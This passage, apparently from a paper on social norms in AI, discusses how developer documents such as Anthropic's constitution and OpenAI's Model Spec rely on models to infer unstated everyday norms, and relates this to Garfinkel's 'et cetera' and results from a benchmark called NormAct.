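AI developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents contain few everyday norms and mostly ask the model to infer them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to attend to standards that users hold but would not think to mention. For example, a programmer probably wants the answer in the programming language they are already using. The constitution also asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It generally favours judgement over strict rules, partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation. Garfinkel thought that rules need an "et cetera" for the same reason.

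The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by authority and let context implicitly override the lowest-ranking ones. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing without mentioning it.

Such documents don't try to list every norm, which would be impossible, but they depend on the model to notice which norm applies. General reminders helped only partly in NormAct, and a developer's document is even more general. Developers can also use these documents in training, which may have a stronger effect than a reminder in a prompt.
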